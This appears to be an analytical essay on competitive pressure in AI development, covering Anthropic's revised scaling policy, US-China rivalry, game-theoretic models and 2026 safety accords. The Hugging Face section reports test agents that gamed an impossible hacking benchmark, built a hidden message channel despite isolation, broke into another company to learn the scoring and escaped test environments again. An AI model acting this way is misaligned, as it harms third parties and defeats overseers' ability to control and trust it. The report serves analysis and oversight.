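Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy used AI Safety Levels to tie more dangerous capabilities to stricter safeguards. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. This condition did not refer to other developers' actions.

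Anthropic removed that requirement when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

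An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay a model powerful enough to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
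| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and some competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the limits of the other rows. The first two rows fit the formal models' results for a large lead and for a stag hunt. The gap is where those models predict the most danger. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) amended the policy in April to state that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom every company already has.

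Competition was one reason for the rewrite, but Anthropic (2026) named three other problems in the post that introduced it. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, but those results were ambiguous. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model against the most capable governments is "currently not possible".

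The first problem is scientific and would exist without any rivals. So would the third, but a company with no rivals could respond to it by waiting. If a company promises to pause until a safeguard is in place, and that safeguard is impossible, it has to stop indefinitely. Anthropic argues against stopping on the grounds that less careful developers would continue. Its stated reason therefore depends on rivalry, but it may also have had reasons that don't, since investors would object to an indefinite stop even without rivals.

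Anthropic emphasized competitors more in its public statements. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". Like a wary player in a stag hunt, Anthropic gave up the commitment because of what it expected its rivals to do.

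People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the company for abandoning hard commitments but thought it more honest to break them openly than silently. If staff joined or outsiders held back criticism because they trusted the commitment to pause, they lost something when Anthropic removed it, even though the company never had to carry it out.

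Some earlier changes to the policy are harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That reason is believable and has little to do with rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the dangers the standard addressed did not require such protection, but it also put that level of safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic may have changed its mind about the risk, or it may have found the rule inconvenient once it had to comply. An analysis of insider threats written well before the deadline would support the first explanation.

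### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published investigations support a narrower explanation than competition among AI labs, which many people blamed.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the trouble began with a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be broken into in the way the instructions required, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store,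 although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated.

About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The agents were able to organize partly because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them at once, some with enough computing budget to run for days.

Wijk and colleagues identified impossible tasks, a shared channel and large numbers as contributing causes. They did not investigate whether haste was another. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how the company handled the incident. But METR's own list of questions for a full investigation includes whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

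OpenAI's account raises more questions about the organization. Agents had started leaving each other messages in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports evidence that OpenAI's training may have contributed to the problem. In its technical report, OpenAI describes what happened next:

- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.
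- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software store. They shut it down and removed the agents' access.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the hacking tests with new restrictions. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its systems, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

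Restarting the tests after two days may look rushed, but it also fits an ordinary mistake. Responders had fixed the flaw they knew about, and OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand what the message board meant. To show that competition mattered, an investigator would need records of why the tests resumed so soon, such as evidence that a release depended on them or that a manager refused a request for more time. A launch deadline for the model that did most of the hacking is an unlikely cause, because that model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI also did not skip the test it was running on the agents, which it uses to decide which safeguards its models need.

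Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This makes it less likely that one careless company was to blame. A shared pressure to hurry could explain the pattern, but shared methods could explain it equally well, since the labs train and test their agents in similar ways.

### The race to the top

If competition can weaken safety practices, it might also spread good ones. Anthropic's founders bet on this idea, which Amodei calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a version in which a careful company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, informs the public about risks, and attracts talented people whom its rivals also want.

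Commercial pressure reaches safety decisions most clearly through recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar but less frequent effects with customers and journalists.

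Recruitment could push companies to take safety seriously in a way that ordinary customers do not, because experienced researchers can judge safety work that customers never see and may care about it a great deal. These researchers are also scarce, so losing them hurts a company. But employees care about other things too. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used their bargaining power to bring back a chief executive when losing him threatened the value of their shares. Recruitment pushes companies toward whatever the most sought-after workers want, which may be safety, money or the chance to work on the best model.

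There is some evidence that rivals copy safety practices. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to its own within months, and that some companies introduced comparable filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such policies. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing the labs for safety commitments in 2023, and the other companies might have written policies anyway.

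The companies copied the practice of publishing a framework, which burdens them far less than delaying a model. The harder promise, to pause whatever rivals do, did not become an industry standard, and Anthropic itself dropped it. On this evidence, the race to the top spreads precautions that are easy to adopt or that help a company's reputation, but there is not yet evidence that it can spread those that would make a company lose its position.

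Critics object that a careful leader also speeds up everyone else. To attract staff and influence rivals, a company needs excellent models, and excellent models push rivals to work faster. Amodei accepts this, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

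Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back until after ChatGPT's release. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Toner and two co-authors, praised this decision and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. But the delay did not prevent the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues can show how much a newcomer's safety research would have to achieve to offset the harm of a closer race. Suppose a leading lab is 0.5 ahead of its nearest rival, with enmity at 0.5, and can therefore take full precautions without losing its lead. A careful newcomer then comes within 0.2 of it, and the highest safety level the leader can sustain falls from 1 to 0.4. If the newcomer also publishes methods that let every lab take the first 0.3 of precautions without slowing down, the leader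 can sustain 0.5, half its original level. To undo the harm, the methods would have to cover the first 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that useful safety research may not make up for a closer race.

But if the newcomer hardly minds losing, with an enmity of 0.2 or less, it would not cut its own precautions to overtake, and the leader could stay fully careful. So a careful company does least harm when it would be content to see a rival win. That attitude is difficult for a lab that exists because it expects to build AI more responsibly than others would.

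Karpf argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei could reply that a poorer Anthropic would have less influence, but that argument would justify almost any commercial step, including those a company with no interest in safety would take. Sacrifices that rivals can see and that a purely commercial company would refuse are better evidence for the race to the top than growth or good intentions. To count such sacrifices, outsiders would need a record of which releases Anthropic delayed, for how long, and whether any competitor then waited too.

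## How rivalry between the United States and China limits restraint

A government can relieve some of the competitive pressure on AI labs by applying the same rule to all of them. If every American developer had to test each new model for three more months, none would lose customers to another American developer by complying. But American law does not bind Moonshot AI or Z.ai, Chinese developers whose best models come close to the American ones, so the rule could still cause American labs to lose ground to Chinese competitors. Labs can cite this risk when they argue against the rule, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to agree with them.

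Amodei accepts that this rivalry limits his own proposal. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on how fast AI may improve, and their governments to seek a similar agreement with authoritarian countries. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, will limit how far democracies can slow down. If American labs slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

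In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest level of safety a leader can sustain is its lead divided by the enmity between the competitors. Amodei's limit matches the case of total enmity, in which the follower takes no precautions and the leader can therefore slow by no more than its lead. If the follower minded losing less, it would take some precautions too, and the leader could slow by more.

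### What a nine-month lead can pay for

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind American ones. Suppose Chinese labs are nine months behind and have been improving at the same speed as American labs. If American labs then slowed down and Chinese labs did not, their lead would shrink.

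| American pace, compared with before | Months until the lead is gone | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 9 months |
| 75% | 36 | 9 months |
| 50% | 18 | 9 months |
| Full stop | 9 | 9 months |

If American labs have a nine-month lead and slow to half speed, Chinese labs catch up in 18 months, having made 18 months' worth of progress to the American labs' nine. A smaller slowdown makes the lead last longer, but American labs can still delay their work by only nine months in total before they lose it.

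Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A nine-month lead can't provide that, even if American labs use all of it. His plan therefore needs either slower progress in China or China's agreement.

If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, a slowdown by American labs might slow Chinese labs too. Developers that are behind can see which methods worked for the leader. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese labs lost one month of progress for every three months that American labs delayed, American labs could delay for 13.5 months before using up a nine-month lead. Nobody knows the real ratio. Anthropic has reported tracing distillation to Chinese labs several times, but outsiders cannot tell how much the distillation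 helped those labs.

### How large the lead is

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model released only four months earlier. According to the research organization Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

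On July 16, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had reset the AI race overnight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, soon found that the model was well behind the most recent American ones at hacking.

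In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap between Kimi K3 and the US frontier in several ways. A backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, while a forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will take to match the best American model.

| Measure | Estimated gap |
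|---|---|
| Backward, on an index weighted toward everyday agent and coding tasks | 1.5 months |
| Backward, on an index that adjusts for how hard each test is | 5.3 months |
| Forward, on the second index, counted from April 2026 | 8.6 to 11 months |

Amodei's limit concerns how long American labs could hold back before China caught up, so it depends on the forward-looking gap. Because scaling01 counted that gap from April 7, when Anthropic launched the comparison model, Mythos Preview, about five to eight months of it remained by mid-July.

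The figures also leave out models that labs have not released. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suggests that the figures might miss another month of American labs' lead because those labs test more thoroughly for safety. If so, American labs are already using some of their lead for safety.

Chinese reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These percentages don't measure how much American labs can slow down, because a three-point gap may take a week to close or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

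### Slowing down without knowing the lead

Suppose American officials think the lead is equally likely to be four, nine or 14 months. The average is still nine, but using nine months no longer has a predictable result:

| Delay chosen | If the lead is 4 | If the lead is 9 | If the lead is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Level | 5 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| 9 months | 5 months behind | Level | 5 months ahead |
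| 14 months | 10 months behind | 5 months behind | Level |

The best length of delay depends on how harmful it would be to fall behind China. If each month of delay counts as a benefit of 1 and each month behind China counts as a harm of 2, a nine-month delay has a net benefit of about 5.7 (9 minus an average harm of 3.3), compared with 4 for a four-month delay. If each month behind counts as a harm of 5, the net benefit of the nine-month delay falls to 0.7, and four months is best. The best choice changes when the harm of a month behind is three times the benefit of a month of delay.

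A government that dreads losing will therefore plan around the smallest lead it considers plausible. In this example, knowing the true lead would let it spend five more months on caution, on average, without falling behind. Better information about Chinese labs would help it slow down, although such information can also encourage corner-cutting when it shows that two competitors are close.

Officials could also slow development in stages, watch what Chinese labs release and speed up again if the gap narrows. That would be safer than choosing a delay in advance, but a release shows what a lab could do weeks or months earlier, so officials would learn late that the gap had narrowed.

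### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into a year or less. In his view, the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, which an authoritarian government could use to keep power indefinitely. Because progress would be so fast, a lead of a few months might decide the outcome.

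Safety is part of this argument. Aschenbrenner thinks a country would need to be far ahead of its rivals to take an extra six months for alignment research at the most dangerous moment. He and Amodei both treat the lead as time that can be used for caution, but Aschenbrenner focuses more on lengthening it, while Amodei wants American labs to start using it now.

In September 2026, Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that a slowdown would let adversaries with no qualms about safety catch up. After agreeing on an AI alert system with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called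 the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

CAISI's tests partly support the claim that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on real software. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai also released it as an open-weight model, so users can download it and remove its safeguards.

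An American lead gives defenders some months to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them, but that doesn't show that racing is the remedy. Defenders benefit only if they use those months, and they would have just as many if both countries developed AI more slowly.

### The case against racing

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in any country's own interest. First, they think its advocates underestimate the dangers. A race leaves less time for safety research, and it could make nuclear war more likely, since a nuclear power that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to act before that happens. Second, they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Third, they think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits with much less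 risk.

The main question is whether a temporary lead could become permanent control. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country nine months ahead has AI that can do tasks almost five times as long as its rival's can. This is a large advantage, but the rival reaches the same level nine months later. To make its control permanent, the leader would have to disable its rivals' projects before they caught up, or its AI would have to improve itself so fast that the gap kept growing.

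Aschenbrenner expects the gap to grow, and this is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024 because, as Amodei observes, AI increasingly builds its successors. But Amodei also fears that this process could move too fast for humans to control, so rushing to win would be most dangerous under the same conditions that would make winning most valuable.

Racing for the sake of safety also requires a government to hurry until it is far ahead and then slow down, while its rival speeds up in response and may steal its models. Officials who have told voters that second place would be a disaster will find it hard to announce that it is now safe to slow down. This political difficulty does not make the strategy incoherent, and a disciplined government could overcome it.

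Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, give some support to both sides. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint can last, but only if each country expects it of the other. James Mitre and Joel Predd, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), take the possibility of a decisive weapon seriously. They also warn that competition for AGI could cause a conflict instead of deterring one, and that countries' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology itself.

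### Whether China is racing

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could help create one. They distinguished between the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race and of someone winning it. Rhetoric can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it makes governments feel insecure, discourages them from talking to each other and makes careful development seem dispensable. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first, and that acting as if it were could provoke it to try.

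In 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's aim is AGI. But the government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, with a target of 90 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. A country that falls a few months behind in adoption loses some business, but it could lose nearly everything if it falls behind in a race to a technology that lets the first country dominate the rest.

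China's chip purchases are useful evidence of how urgently it is pursuing AGI because they cost money. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under license. According to Bessent, they have ordered few while China builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably buy every good chip it could get. China seems more to be preparing for a long contest in which it doesn't want to depend on an opponent. However, some Chinese companies may have needed fewer H200s because they were renting better chips abroad.

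American claims about the AI race sometimes go beyond the evidence, as when Kimi K3's results on a few tests were described as the end of the American lead. But outsiders can test the AI gap when a Chinese company publishes its models, which they could not do with the imaginary missile gap of the Cold War.

Amodei's limit applies even if China isn't racing, because Chinese labs that continued at their present speed would pass American labs that slowed down enough. China's intentions matter more to how much harm this would do. If China mainly wants to use AI in its factories and offices, each month behind would do the United States much less harm than Aschenbrenner supposes, and the United States can risk slowing down by more than a cautious estimate of its lead.

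### Chinese objections to a slowdown

Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was publicly expressing the same second thoughts as the American executives. Chinese officials and commentators do discuss AI safety, and the government has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023. But the officials and commentators object to the American proposal and the motives behind it.

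Within a week, China's state-run newspaper Global Times published an investigation of the executives' statements, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). In it, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, accuses the leading companies of trying to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that testing and auditing requirements would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, which can easily afford them. The newspaper also points out that Anthropic kept signing enormous computing deals, and that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that the company planned to raise $100 billion from the public.

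Sacks made much the same charge, so it doesn't come only from people loyal to Beijing. The timing is weak evidence for it, though. According to Martin, AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, which a company about to sell shares would not want. Altman said on the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers depends on the rule. Expensive audits for every developer would favor large companies, as Liu argues, but a limit on how fast the most capable models may improve would hold back the leaders while developers with weaker models caught up.

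China has reason to object to Amodei's proposal, however, because he combines pacing with continued limits on chip sales to China and stronger action against distillation. He has written that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept working to keep it behind. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries that both hold back have an even chance of reaching AGI first. But a country that starts nine months behind has much less to gain from mutual restraint, and may want something in return, such as access to chips or a guaranteed share of the benefits.

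The Chinese government has not ruled out cooperation. On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about Amodei's essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for all parties to develop AI jointly, openly and for the good of all. Earlier in the year, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Fudan University (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for AI cooperation remained promising. It is unclear from either statement whether China would accept a limit on the speed of AI development.

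### Export controls

The United States cannot regulate Chinese labs directly, but it can restrict their access to chips. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. Data centers abroad must now identify the users behind these customers, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licenses, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

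In the earlier example, American labs at half speed used up a nine-month lead in 18 months. If chip shortages cut Chinese progress to 80 percent of its former speed, the lead would last 30 months and allow 15 months of delay. Alternatively, American labs could run at 80 percent for as long as the shortage lasted without losing any of their lead. By this reasoning, export controls give American labs room to slow down, which is one reason a supporter of pacing might want them.

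But labs can use that room for safety only if the government lets them. Tang says the controls are meant to keep an edge over China in AI. If officials value that edge for its own sake, American labs may develop AI as quickly as before and end up further ahead.

Controls also make it harder to get China to agree. Liang Huaixin, a national security researcher in Beijing, told Global Times that such demands are made in the name of AI safety but are meant to preserve American dominance. The new rule took effect on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. If China responds by building a strong chip industry of its own, the United States will eventually lose this way of slowing it down.

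The two governments could bargain over the controls, with the United States selling more chips in exchange for limits that it could verify. Records of who uses large data centers, which the new rule requires in some cases, would help inspectors check those limits. American officials have not publicly offered such a bargain, which would mean giving up some of the lead that the controls protect.

### What governments agreed in 2026

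At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American version refers to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents".

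An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It might also help both governments reach a similar view of the danger, which Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation. But reporting an accident also reveals something about what a country's labs can do, so a government may prefer to keep quiet. Two months after the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

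Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why they could agree on it. None of these steps requires either country to give up any of its position in the race.

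Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. On November 30 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The proposal covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It would loosen Amodei's limit only if the independent checks gave the United States and China good evidence that each other's labs were holding back.

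## Why companies find it hard to slow down together

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the speed of AI development, and American companies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese labs pass them. Within that lead, they could still agree on a slower pace, but each company would need to know that the others also want to slow down. The agreement would have to be legal and include a measurable limit, a way to check that every company keeps to it, and a response to any company that doesn't.

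### What makes rivals willing to hold back

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The game from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can show how these conditions relate to each other. With a 20 percent risk of doom, a company in that game has an expected payoff of 0 if both sides pause, −10 if it builds alone, −18 if both build and −26 if it pauses alone.

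| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company expects its rival to hold back | It must be at least 44% confident |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth a lot | 0 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is bad for everyone | −18 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs little | 8 worse than racing too |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains little | 10 worse than mutual restraint |

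A company needs less trust when it would lose less by misjudging its rival. If holding back alone were only 4 worse than racing too, the company would need to be 29 percent confident that its rival would also hold back. A penalty of 10 for racing alone would lower the requirement by the same amount.

Askell and colleagues also want to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that companies' interests conflict more than they do. In a stag hunt, correcting these beliefs can be enough to get companies to cooperate. But at a 5 percent risk of doom, the same game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust could help only if a company faced a penalty of more than 5 for racing alone.

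### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions.

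In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to a promise of low enmity, which would let a rival that is ahead stay careful.

OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Rivals could not safely rely on this promise, because OpenAI would decide which projects counted as safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter has no measurable criteria for either. Leaders who believe their own lab is the most careful could act in good faith for years without finding a project they thought deserved their help.

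In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, Altman's *Our principles* (2026). Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the statement does not mention stepping aside for a safer project, and concludes that OpenAI will no longer do so. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, since OpenAI's charter, which contains that commitment, was still on its website in June.

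Under the new principles, OpenAI instead expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Anthropic had made a similar change two months earlier, when it dropped its own commitment to pause and set out what the whole industry should do. Both companies now rely more on collective action, so it matters more whether collective action can work.

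### Learning that rivals want to slow down

Worried companies can keep racing because each underestimates how worried the others are. They lack common knowledge, which would require each company to know that the others want to slow down, to know that the others know the same about it, and so on. Public statements help create common knowledge more than private conversations do, because a company can't be sure what its rivals have said to each other in private.

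In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

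John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. The comments show what some influential employees wanted, but they were personal and did not commit the employers to anything.

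In June, Anthropic had gone further, writing that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A player in a stag hunt would behave this way, cooperating if assured that the others will too. Felstead thinks the lack of such assurance also explains why no lab paused after a 2023 open letter called for a pause.

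On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law hindered this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

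The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to Berkowitz. An hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Musk's reply may have mattered most, because one company expected to race can spoil an agreement for the rest. In the example with a 20 percent risk of doom, a lab with three rivals who decide independently would need to be about 76 percent confident that each would hold back too before doing so itself. But companies that will slow down only if the others do are not deciding independently, so a public signal that makes one of them more willing also sways the others.

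The signal still committed the four executives to little. None of them named a limit or a date, and they may not have meant the same thing by "pacing". Amodei defined it as taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm this. A company could accept that definition and believe that it already takes adequate time.

Even in Anthropic's case, a competitor would have to guess what agreement the company would sign. Five months after Anthropic said it might pause temporarily if others did, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", while still arguing for a slower pace. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant a general halt.

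### What the companies did next

*Fortune* reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. The pause is evidence against the strongest version of the structural claim, since OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. But a company that finds a security flaw has its own reasons to stop and fix it. Holding back a working model for months while competitors release theirs would be a much greater sacrifice.

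Three days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

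- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into systems without permission.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

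The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord imposes no legal requirements, though it says that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a lab could comply fully and still go faster than before. The accord could nevertheless help with a later agreement on speed, because outside evaluators and regular meetings would be useful for that too. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks described it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

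On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched several products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Basu also cites reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

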